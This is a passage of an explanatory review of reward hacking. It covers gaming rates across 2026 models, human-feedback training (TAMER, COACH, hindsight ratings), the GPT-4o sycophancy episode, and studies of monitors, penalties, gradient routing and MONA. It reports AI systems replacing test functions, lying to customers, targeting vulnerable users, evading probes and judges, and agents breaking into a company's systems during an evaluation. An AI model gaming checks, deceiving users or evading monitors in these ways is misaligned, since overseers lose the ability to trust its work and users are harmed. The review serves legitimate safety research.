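Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar result in August 2026. After they trained a model in flawed environments, it misbehaved more widely, but mainly when it could see a grader. Unlike the session experiments, this study changed the model's weights, so visibility may have mattered because training had taught the model to look for a grader to exploit.

Hiding the scorer may not be enough if an agent goes looking for it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

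Few of these studies vary only whether the agent can see its score. McKee-Reid and colleagues compared single attempts with sessions in which the model saw its reward, reflected and tried again, so their result doesn't separate the effect of seeing the reward from the effects of reflecting and retrying. The second recitation study hid the test answers but also told the agents about a hidden test. SpecBench changed which tests the agents could see, but not whether they saw a score. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, compares two sets of instructions while the agent works towards a public score.

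A cleaner experiment would keep the agent, task, instructions and number of attempts the same and change only whether the agent can read the scorer's code. A second version could hide the code and change only whether the agent sees its score. Until someone runs these experiments on a range of tasks, it is reasonable to believe that a visible scorer makes gaming easier, but we can't reliably estimate by how much.

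### Rates in late 2026

Current models differ enormously in how often they game a test. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios as part of its Frontier Hazard Tracker. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports these rates:

| Model | Developer | Rate of gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
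| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the two companies' models took the first seven places. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps editorial control over the conclusions.

With only 25 scenarios, small differences between models mean little. One run of each scenario could give only multiples of 4 percent, so a rate of 0.8 percent implies repeated runs or partial scores. Repeated runs make the rate for each scenario more precise, but they don't add new situations in which a model might game its score. A model that always gamed one scenario and never gamed the others would have a rate of 4 percent, so a single scenario could account for nearly all of the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. It could not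 account for Gemini's rate of 62.8 percent, which would require gaming at least 16 of the 25 scenarios if they all count equally.

Wording is another source of uncertainty. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested OpenAI and Anthropic models on four scenarios and found that the results were highly sensitive to changes in the prompt. Gray Swan's larger set of 25 scenarios should give steadier results, but a model with a low rate on them could still behave badly under other instructions. If developers tune their models to rank better on these scenarios, the rates will also fall faster than gaming does elsewhere.

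## Is a person's immediate reaction a good training signal?

A person watching a system can react within a second of each action, by pressing a button or saying "good", and nobody has to write a scoring program first. These reactions can train the system quickly when the person can see whether the action was good, but they can mislead it when an action can please the person before the result is known. How well this works also depends largely on whether the system treats a reaction as information or as points to collect.

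### TAMER: predicting the trainer's reaction

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict the trainer's reaction to each action in each situation, then takes the action with the best predicted reaction. It learns nothing from silence, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

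A TAMER agent tries to maximize the trainer's immediate approval, while most reinforcement learners try to maximize total future reward. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe this as setting the discount factor γ to zero. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's later effects, so the reaction is a complete judgment of that action. The reaction also comes soon after the action, which removes most of the credit assignment problem.

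In fast tasks, it can still be hard to tell which action a person is reacting to. In Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it acts about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that each reaction referred to something the trainer saw between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, and divided the credit accordingly. If the trainer presses a key just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 percent, and the two before that get 37.5 percent each.

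When nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, their reactions gave the agents a fast start but not the best final result. After two practice runs, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game, while a standard reinforcement learner that Knox and Stone tried cleared only about 30 after hundreds of games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they couldn't improve the agent further. An automatic search method from earlier research made no progress for 500 games but eventually cleared more than 580,000 lines per game.

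Tetris suits TAMER because the trainer can see at once where a piece has landed. Knox and Stone left open how to adapt it to tasks where the agent's behaviour is sometimes hidden or its results come late.

### COACH: comparing an action with past behaviour

TAMER treats a reaction as a judgement of the action alone, although Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people's reactions also depend on the learner's past behaviour. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. The dog's behaviour in the first two rounds differed between groups, but in the third round every dog took the same safe, slow route. The table shows the average reaction to the first step of that round, on a scale from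 −50 to 50.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average reaction to the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad: crossed the forbidden squares | +9.8 |
| Passable: took the safe, slow route | −18.3 |
| Good: took the shortest safe route | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it when it wasn't, so their reactions resembled advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues built this idea into COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It adjusts the policy directly, making an action more likely after praise and less likely after criticism.

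Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 when the agent nearly always chooses the worst action, and about −1 once it nearly always chooses the best. A trainer can therefore praise a half-right action early in training and criticise it later without contradiction. When the agent reliably chooses the best action, that action's advantage is close to zero and the trainer can stop reacting.

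A test on a small wheeled robot showed how TAMER can go wrong. The trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it then drove forward.

In a made-up example, TAMER might predict a reaction of 5 for staying and 3 for driving forward. A reward of 1 for staying is lower than predicted, so it reduces the prediction for staying. If that prediction falls to 2, driving forward becomes the better choice. With COACH, however, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

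COACH taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. The trainer was one of the researchers, though, so the test doesn't show that an ordinary user could do the same. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback consists of advantages. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges. Neither TAMER nor COACH learns from silence, although Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) point out that some trainers use silence as a signal.

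### How a learner can profit from praise

If people's reactions were exact advantages, a learner could not gain reward by going in circles. With a fixed policy, no other rewards and no discounting, the advantages around a loop add up to zero, for the same reason that Ng and colleagues' safe bonus does. But people tend to praise progress more than they punish undoing it.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked people to teach a virtual dog to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. The path went up two squares and then right two, and the garden filled the space inside the bend. Participants reacted on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with −0.5 for scolding and +0.5 for praise.

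Suppose a trainer praises every correct move, scolds every wrong one and gives treats when the dog enters the house. The dog can then take this detour:

| Move | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Up along the path | +0.5 |
| Up along the path | +0.5 |
| Right along the path | +0.5 |
| Down into the garden | −0.5 |
| Down, still in the garden | −0.5 |
| Left out of the garden, back to the start | +0.5 |
| Whole loop | +1.0 |

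Walking straight to the house takes four moves and earns 2.5 points, while circling the loop once before going in takes ten moves and earns 3.5. With no time limit and no discounting, a dog that maximized its points would keep circling and never go in.

The participants' reactions made this loop worth 1.20 points on average, and 36 of the 39 participants created at least one loop that earned points overall. One large group praised the dog for stepping onto any path square, even in the wrong direction, so the dog could earn praise by walking back and forth.

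Trainers gave less praise as the dog improved. After the dog had performed perfectly for two days of game time, the loop yielded 0.67 points. In another experiment, after seven perfect days, it yielded 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. But the researchers had scripted this dog's improvement. A real learner might discover the loop early, when it yields the most points, and never improve enough for the praise to fade.

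Ho and colleagues then had 180 people teach programs that actually learned. Some programs treated each reaction as evidence about which action was correct, and people could teach them the whole task. Others were designed to maximise their total reward. They learned to stay on the path but kept collecting praise there instead of entering the house, and their trainers did not respond by praising them less. The reward maximisers were capable of learning the task. In simulations, a trainer that rewarded only arrival at the house and punished mistakes could teach it to both kinds of program.

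A TAMER agent would avoid the detour in the table because it compares only immediate reactions. On the path square next to the house, for example, entering the house earns +1 and stepping into the garden earns −0.5. The agent could still walk back and forth if the trainer praised both directions equally.

People also seem to expect a correction to work without a real penalty. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect punishments that convey a message but impose no loss to be as effective as those that do impose one. A learner that understands the message can use such a correction, but one that only adds up points would learn nothing from it.

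Treating reactions as information removes the incentive to undo progress and repeat it, but it doesn't help when the reaction itself is mistaken.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

A customer may rate a shop assistant highly, then discover at home that the television lacks a feature the assistant promised. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with shopping chatbots. Each customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and chooses among three products. The chatbot can see a full description of each product, but the customer has to ask the chatbot about the features.

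Liang and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter language model play the customers. Each simulated customer talked to two chatbots, decided what to buy from each, and said which service it preferred. In the usual version, it gave this preference right after the conversations. In the hindsight version, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product it bought had the required feature. The researchers trained smaller models on about 10,000 of these preferences for each kind of chatbot.

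A separate score measured the customer's true benefit. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 when a suitable television costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The two training methods are PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model, and DPO, which trains directly on the preferences.

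| Training | Satisfaction | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate preference | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, preference after simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate preference | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, preference after simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers were almost perfectly satisfied with the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, but on average they did worse than if they had bought nothing. Their average score of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of them bought something unsuitable, because no purchase can score below −1. In one conversation, the chatbot recommended the cheapest television and said it had 8K resolution, although the television's description did not specify the resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly recommended the cheapest television known to have 8K resolution.

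Satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit fell, so the system was over-optimising the measure it was shown. The same happened with advice about restaurants and online courses.

Liang and colleagues also tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, with half using each one. Participants gave a rating from 1 to 5 after choosing whether to buy. The researchers then told buyers whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

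| Average result with human participants | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users gave the two chatbots nearly the same immediate ratings, even though one left its users much worse off. A company choosing between them by those ratings would have had almost no reason to prefer the better one. Among users of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, a person's first rating also had no significant correlation with how much they actually benefited.

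### How far can simulated hindsight replace the real thing?

Simulated hindsight changes what the chatbot can gain from a false promise. Suppose an honest answer leads a customer to buy nothing and give a rating of 3, while a lie leads to an unsuitable purchase and a rating of 5, so immediate feedback favours the lie. If the customer sees a simulated outcome before rating and lowers the 5 to a 1, the honest answer has the higher rating.

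For this to work, the simulator must produce the outcome without relying on the chatbot's claims, or the lie could influence the simulated outcome as well as the customer. Liang and colleagues therefore keep the conversation out of the simulator's prediction of what happens. The simulator can still make mistakes, but the chatbot has no incentive to cause them. When they used the small chatbot's underlying model as the simulator, PPO training still gave a true benefit of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator.

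A simulator that is independent of the conversation can still be inaccurate, however. If it wrongly predicts that a medicine is safe, it will reward a chatbot for recommending the medicine, even if the chatbot never tried to deceive anyone. Shopping is unusually easy to simulate because the outcome depends mainly on an existing product description. To judge advice about a career or an illness, a simulator would have to predict what happens in a person's life, with no such description to check.

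The human study also used a mild form of hindsight. Participants spent about five minutes on an invented purchase, using chatbot answers that the researchers had generated in advance, and they read about the outcome instead of experiencing it. The study therefore shows that people change their ratings when they learn a relevant fact, but not that they would give the same ratings after owning a television for a year.

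The evidence that the simulated customer resembles a real one is also limited. In a separate study, the simulator's preferred chatbot matched the majority choice of 30 people in all ten scenarios, and its shopping decisions matched people's in 95 percent of cases. But with only ten scenarios, a simulator that matched the majority choice 75 percent of the time would still match it in all ten about 6 percent of the time.

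Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on what a rater can miss by looking only N steps ahead. The comparison between two chatbots can differ from the comparison over the whole future by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. With a reward range of 1, γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the limit is about 0.05. With γ = 0.99, which gives distant consequences more weight, it is about 60. The proof is therefore most reassuring when later consequences count for little, whereas the case for hindsight is strongest when they count for a lot.

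Even accurate hindsight can leave out the options a person didn't choose. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot said only the $950 model was suitable, and the customer bought it. The customer had no reason to complain, because the dishwasher met the requirement and they never heard of the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle" hindsight, which reveals everything, but real customers rarely have that information.

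### Users' approval and the GPT-4o update

An assistant can also learn to please some users at their own expense while treating the rest well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Adding safety training or filtering the training data with another language model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

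This kind of gaming is hard to find with ordinary tests. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 users will include no vulnerable ones about 36 percent of the time. An average rating across all users would hide the problem too, especially if the manipulated users are satisfied.

A similar problem reached a widely used product in 2025. On April 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that, together, these changes had weakened the main reward signal,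 which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

Adding user ratings to the reward can lead training to favour flattery, even if the ratings are a useful signal. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If user ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the candid answer still leads by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. At 40 percent, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, and training will start to favour it.

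OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the change came from the thumbs-up data. The company described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the new reward. It also said users' saved memories could sometimes make the sycophancy worse.

The tests before release were misleading because they also relied in part on user approval. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the model because the other results looked good. Since approval was already part of the training reward, the A/B test could not serve as a held-out measure.

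### What users can judge on the spot

Users can often recognise a rude tone, an ignored instruction or code that won't run. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because users may give one to a correct answer or to a false one they wanted to hear. Designers therefore have more reason to trust immediate complaints about visible faults than praise for advice. Complaints can also mislead, since a user may dislike a correct answer that contradicts them.

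To check whether an answer was true, a designer needs a fact that the answer can't change, such as the product description in Liang and colleagues' shop. The designer usually has to wait to find out whether the answer helped. Cursor partly does this by testing whether an edit stays in the codebase, since a programmer who liked the edit at first may still remove it when it causes trouble. But by the time an edit fails, other people may have changed the code around it, so the designer again has to work out which action caused the failure.

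## What happens when a monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward?

A monitor can judge an attempt as soon as it ends, so a designer doesn't have to wait to see how the work turns out. But once the verdict affects training, it becomes part of the measure the policy is shown. The policy can then get more reward by gaming less, or by gaming in ways the monitor misses.

### Three ways to act on a flag

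A designer can apply a fixed penalty, apply one proportional to suspicion, or drop flagged attempts. Suppose a correct program and one that games the test each earn 3.5 points, while a wrong one earns 0.5. Suspicion runs from 0 to 1, the monitor flags attempts with suspicion above 0.5, and the largest penalty is 3. The table shows each attempt's advantage in an invented group of four, not divided by the standard deviation.

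| Attempt | Suspicion | No monitor | Fixed penalty | Proportional penalty | Dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming, flagged | 0.8 | +0.75 | −1.5 | −0.75 | no effect |
| Gaming, missed | 0.2 | +0.75 | +1.5 | +1.05 | +1 |
| Honest and correct | 0.1 | +0.75 | +1.5 | +1.35 | +1 |
| Honest but wrong | 0.1 | −2.25 | −1.5 | −1.65 | −2 |

All three methods reinforce the missed gaming attempt more strongly than training without a monitor does, but they differ in how much the policy can learn about the monitor. A proportional penalty reveals the most, because any drop in suspicion raises the reward, even for an honest answer. A fixed penalty reveals only whether an attempt crossed the threshold. Dropping flagged attempts reveals the least, because a dropped attempt has no advantage of its own.

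### Monitors that failed during training

Wong and colleagues compared these options on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments with a loophole. In the main one, the model solved programming problems and could earn full reward by replacing the function that ran the tests. In the second, a medical chat, it earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the third, it wrote short biographies for a reward that weighted detail twice as heavily as accuracy, and it learned to invent facts. The model answered without writing out its reasoning. The researchers ran every experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

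The experiments used two kinds of monitor, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal signals, and a judge, which is a larger language model that reads its answer. A coding run counted as gaming if gamed answers outnumbered correct ones or if the model's accuracy collapsed. Without a monitor, all ten runs ended in gaming. With a fixed penalty from an ordinary probe or judge, most runs still did, and the trained models solved about as many problems as the untrained one.

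The models had learned to produce outputs that the monitors missed. With probes, a model first exploited errors the probe had made from the start. Later, the model's internal signals also changed, so the probe gave the same text a lower score than it would have given using the original model's signals. This later change is more worrying because other tools that read those signals might also stop working, but it was largely confined to the layer the probe read and one nearby. Wong and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and colleagues, which found that penalising suspicious visible reasoning can fail to stop gaming and can teach a model to hide its intentions.

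A monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it would work in training. On a fixed set of coding answers, the monitors Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 were almost equally accurate, at 85.7 and 85.2 percent. But models trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for those trained with Qwen3 235B. More capable monitors generally worked better. Letting the monitor reason before its verdict improved results with Qwen3 235B but worsened them with GLM 5.1.

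A judge kept out of training is not a fully independent check if it shares weaknesses with the judge used in training. In three training runs against Qwen3 235B, its accuracy fell by 43 percent. Three other judges that played no part in the training lost 30 to 34 percent on the same answers.

### Why random errors do less harm

To separate accuracy from exploitability, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. These monitors make mistakes, but a model can't learn to cause them. Simulated monitors with 70 or 90 percent accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training.

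With the 90-percent monitor, honest work also pays better than gaming. A gamed answer earns 3.5 points and loses 3 of them nine times in ten:

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest answer earns 0.5 for code that compiles and another 3 if it is correct, which happens about 35 percent of the time when gaming begins to spread. The monitor wrongly penalises one honest answer in ten:

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

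If the model could always game in a way the monitor missed, gaming would be worth 3.5. Honest work would earn less even with every answer correct, because false alarms would reduce its average to 3.2. A monitor whose errors are random can still be too inaccurate. By the same calculation, if the monitor is 70 percent accurate, gaming is worth 1.4 and honest work 0.65.

### How strong the signal should be

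Wong and colleagues measured a monitor's influence by comparing the average penalty with the rest of the reward during the first 20 training steps. They varied this influence by changing the size of the penalty, the threshold, and how they applied the verdict. The greater the influence, the fewer runs ended in gaming (a correlation of −0.65). When penalties were small or rare, the models didn't need to adapt to the monitor and gamed anyway, occasionally losing some reward.

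Stronger signals from probes were also correlated with larger changes in the models' internal signals, though more weakly (0.24 in magnitude). The worst results came from a proportional penalty worth up to twice the reward for a correct answer. In 40 percent of those runs, the model stopped solving problems and gave worthless answers that drew little or no penalty. Before then, nearly every answer had been penalized, and the average penalty was almost as large as the reward for a correct answer, so the model could gain about as much by reducing the penalty as by solving the problem.

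A run can also look successful while the monitor gets worse at detecting gaming. In one case, the model never gamed, and a probe with a low threshold went from flagging about 60 percent of attempts at the start to almost none by the end. All those flags were false alarms, and the model had changed in a way that avoided them. On known examples of gaming, the probe caught 89 percent before the run and 48 percent after it. If the model had started to game later, the probe would probably have missed much of it.

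A probe trained on gamed answers from three earlier runs did better than the ordinary probe. When the researchers repeated those runs with the new probe in place, the models didn't game the measure and their internal signals didn't change. In seven new runs, the probe still suppressed gaming, but the signals shifted about as much as they had with the ordinary probe. Few developers could afford to do a full training run twice, first to collect examples and then with the probe.

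### Why dropping flagged attempts was not enough

Dropping the attempts that a probe flagged completely prevented the change in internal signals, but it did not stop gaming, because the models could still exploit the probe's original errors. Dropping the attempts that judges flagged brought no benefit.

Better labels would not have been enough. Even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to drop every gamed answer, four of the ten runs ended in gaming. The label applied only to answers that replaced the test function, passed the replacement and failed the real tests. Answers that replaced the function but also passed the real tests stayed in training with full reward. The model therefore learned to replace the function, and nothing taught it that this was wrong. Composer likewise did not learn to avoid invalid calls from the attempts Cursor discarded.

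### Easier problems and partial rewards

Even without a monitor, gaming was more common when the task was harder. Wong and colleagues made three training sets of equal size, on which the untrained model solved 20, 38 and 49 percent of the problems. All ten unmonitored runs on the hardest set ended in gaming, compared with six of ten on the easiest, where gaming also began about 70 steps later. Doubling the length of the easy runs made almost no difference, so the models weren't just taking longer to reach the same result.

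One likely reason is that gaming is reinforced less when more honest attempts succeed. Suppose 1 of the 16 attempts at a problem is gamed. If 3 others succeed honestly, the gamed attempt has an advantage of 3 × (1 − 4/16) = 2.25. If 8 others do, its advantage is 3 × (1 − 9/16), or about 1.3. A monitor adds to this effect. With the simulated 90-percent monitor, honest work is worth 0.8 at a success rate of 20 percent, the same as gaming. At 49 percent, honest work is worth about 1.7.

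Partial rewards had no such benefit and were no substitute for closing the loophole. When the researchers rewarded each test passed instead of only passing all of them, gaming began slightly later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the final rates of gaming were nearly the same. Partial credit reduced the advantage of the earliest gamed answers because it raised the average they had to beat. But in two runs, one of which had no loophole, it also caused the models' answers to grow suddenly until they hit the length limit, and their accuracy collapsed.

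### Applying the lessons to the other two tasks

Wong and colleagues then lowered the monitors' thresholds and used easier training examples for the medical chat and the biographies. They also chose a more capable judge, and when the monitor was a probe, they dropped flagged attempts instead of penalising them. The table compares the rate of gaming with the rate in training without a monitor.

| Task and monitor | Effect of the ordinary monitor | Change with the improved version (percentage points) |
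|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | None | −22.4 |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies, probe | None | −9 |
| Biographies, judge | None | −86.2 |

Both improved monitors in the medical chat reduced gaming to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe did this with a very low threshold, which flagged 48 percent of the non-gaming answers in a test set. Dropping so many good answers lowered performance by only 1.2 points, so false alarms may be acceptable when training examples are plentiful.

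After training with the improved judge, the model produced almost no gamed biographies, which the researchers defined as those with a high score for detail and a very low one for accuracy. But the average accuracy score was still only 0.32, compared with 0.11 without a monitor and 0.49 when the reward gave detail and accuracy equal weight. Correcting the reward worked better than monitoring a model trained on the faulty one.

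All these results come from one small model and from loopholes the researchers already knew about. A larger model might adapt in other ways, and a developer who doesn't know the loophole can't check whether a monitor catches it.

### Penalties that held

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success with penalties in *HACKTRACE*. Their agent, based on Qwen3-8B, had up to three turns to solve a programming problem, and it could pass by editing the tests or writing in the expected answers. Their monitor is also a probe, and it adds only a few milliseconds because it reads the signals the agent produces while writing code.

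They trained the monitor to recognise attempts at gaming, whether or not the attempt worked. When the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful gaming were poor at ranking attempts above honest work, and often ranked them below it. Wong and colleagues' perfect dropping failed because of a similar labelling problem, in which the label left out some answers that had replaced the test function.

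In reinforcement learning, a solution that passed the visible tests earned 1 point, minus the suspicion score times a penalty weight. One series of experiments gave these results on new problems:

| Penalty weight | Reward for gaming with a suspicion score of 1 | Gamed share of passing solutions (%) | Honest passes per attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 81.6 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81.3 | 9.5 |
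| 1 | 0 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| 10 | −9 | 2.7 | 27.4 |

An honest failure that raises no suspicion earns 0. At a weight of 0.5, gaming earns more than that even when the monitor is certain, so the penalty has almost no effect. Weights of 2 and 10 make detected gaming clearly worse than failing, and across all the experiments they reduced the gamed share from 82 to 91 percent down to 1 to 5 percent. Some programs that passed honestly were still incorrect. With strong penalties, about 16 to 17 percent of attempts were honest and also passed the hidden tests, compared with 3 to 6 percent without a penalty.

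Other monitors gave mixed results as penalties. One based on structural features of the finished code and tests remained effective for 240 steps, with 1.2 percent of passing solutions gamed. One based on the words in the files failed. At first, it rated a gamed solution as more suspicious than an honest one 96 percent of the time, but by step 240 it did so only 14 percent of the time, far worse than chance. Gaming had risen again, to 46 percent of passing solutions in training. The probe, which had no role in that run's training, still flagged 96 percent of the gamed solutions.

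These penalties may have kept working partly because the agent had less opportunity to find their weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues trained on eight attempts per step for 120 steps, or 960 attempts, and extended some runs to 360 steps. Wong and colleagues used 256 attempts per step for 400 steps, or more than 100,000 attempts. It may also have helped that the probe in *HACKTRACE* was trained on the same model's solutions to similar problems, as was the probe that worked best for Wong and colleagues. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither shows that a penalty would keep working throughout a large commercial training run.

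The instructions in the collected examples told the agent to pass "by any means necessary", which may also have made gaming more common. When the agent could edit the tests, removing that phrase made little difference, with shortcuts in 19.5 percent of attempts without it and 16.3 percent with it. When the tests were read-only, the original instructions also said that recognising the example inputs was acceptable. Removing both statements reduced the rate from 22 percent to 0.9 percent.

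### Keeping the verdict out of the reward

A designer can also let the verdict decide which part of a network learns from an attempt, and leave the reward alone. This is called gradient routing. In the version tested by Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, it works as follows:

1. The designer adds two small sets of new parameters to a trained model and freezes the rest. One set is to keep and the other is to remove later.
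2. The model attempts tasks with both sets switched on.
3. If the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only the removable set, at double strength. Otherwise it updates both.
4. At intervals, the model also trains with only the permanent set switched on, usually on separate tasks without a loophole, so that this set learns to work alone.
5. After training, the designer deletes the removable set.

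A flagged attempt keeps its full reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding flags. Without the double strength, flagged behaviour would be reinforced less than other behaviour, and this hidden penalty would give the model a reason to avoid flags.

Ward and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B in Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic environment, where the model can change the puzzle or the checking program. Their monitor detected only one of three kinds of gaming. With a penalty, the model stopped using that kind but gamed in an undetected way in about 26 percent of attempts, so a developer relying on the monitor would have seen no gaming. With routing, the model gamed openly during training, in up to 38 percent of attempts. After the researchers deleted the removable set, it gamed in 1.6 percent of attempts, compared with 4.7 percent for the starting model. It also solved about 16 percentage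 points more puzzles than the starting model when gaming was impossible.

Deleting half of the new parameters would not have been enough by itself, since the model still gamed about 22 percent of the time after the deletion when both sets had learned from every attempt. Routing may have worked partly because detected gaming still earned reward during training, which put little pressure on the model to find another kind. But routing also worked in some smaller tasks where the model used undetected gaming throughout. Ward and colleagues suggest that the removable set may absorb what the different kinds of gaming have in common, but they call their evidence for this weak.

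They also used routing to train a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded attempts at coding tasks. Half the recordings contained gaming, and they labelled only a fifth of those. When told to game, the model did so in none of 99 new tasks, while a model trained on recordings perfectly filtered to remove gaming did so in roughly 30 percent. Without that instruction, most methods kept gaming below about 5 percent, so routing had little room to help. They did only one training run for each method.

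For their reinforcement-learning experiments, Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which penalties fail, and used simple programs with fixed blind spots as monitors. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often routing would beat a penalty in practice, or how it would work with a language model as the judge. Routing often gave worse results on the intended task than a penalty did, possibly because some useful skills ended up in the deleted parameters. Routing also depends on the gaming that the monitor detects resembling the gaming it misses. In one small task, the researchers swapped which kinds of gaming the monitor could detect, and the model then gamed about 60 percent of the time after the deletion. And since routing leaves the faulty reward in place, a model may come to game on every attempt, leaving no honest attempts to reinforce.

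## Which designs reduce gaming, and how can gaming be detected?

Penalties, dropped attempts and gradient routing all need a monitor that recognises at least some of the gaming. Without a monitor, designers can still reduce the incentive to game, for example by using easier tasks, crediting only the worst step, or asking users for ratings once they know the outcome. MONA and decoupled approval restrict which rewards can reinforce an action, and are meant to work even when nobody can detect the gaming.

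### MONA: later rewards don't count

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it. An agent can therefore learn to make an early move whose only use is to make a later check easier to pass. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Their method, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", trains each action as follows:

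1. The agent acts and receives any immediate reward.
2. An overseer, which can be a person or a model, judges how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to predict this and doesn't see what happens next.
3. Training reinforces the action according to the sum of the immediate reward and the overseer's approval.
4. The agent takes its next action. Rewards for that action don't flow back to the earlier one.

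If r is the immediate reward, a the approval and γ the discount factor, the credit for the action at step t is

Ordinary training: (r_t + a_t) + γ(r_{t+1} + a_{t+1}) + γ²(r_{t+2} + a_{t+2}) + …

MONA: r_t + a_t

Suppose the developer in the duration task asks the agent to write the ten visible tests itself and then the function. The agent can test ten different durations, or it can test "1h 30m" ten times. The overseer slightly prefers the varied tests, but the repeated one is much easier to pass. With no discounting, the choice of tests earns this credit:

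| Tests the agent writes | Approval | Share of tests the function later passes | Credit, ordinary training | Credit, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different durations | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| "1h 30m" ten times | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

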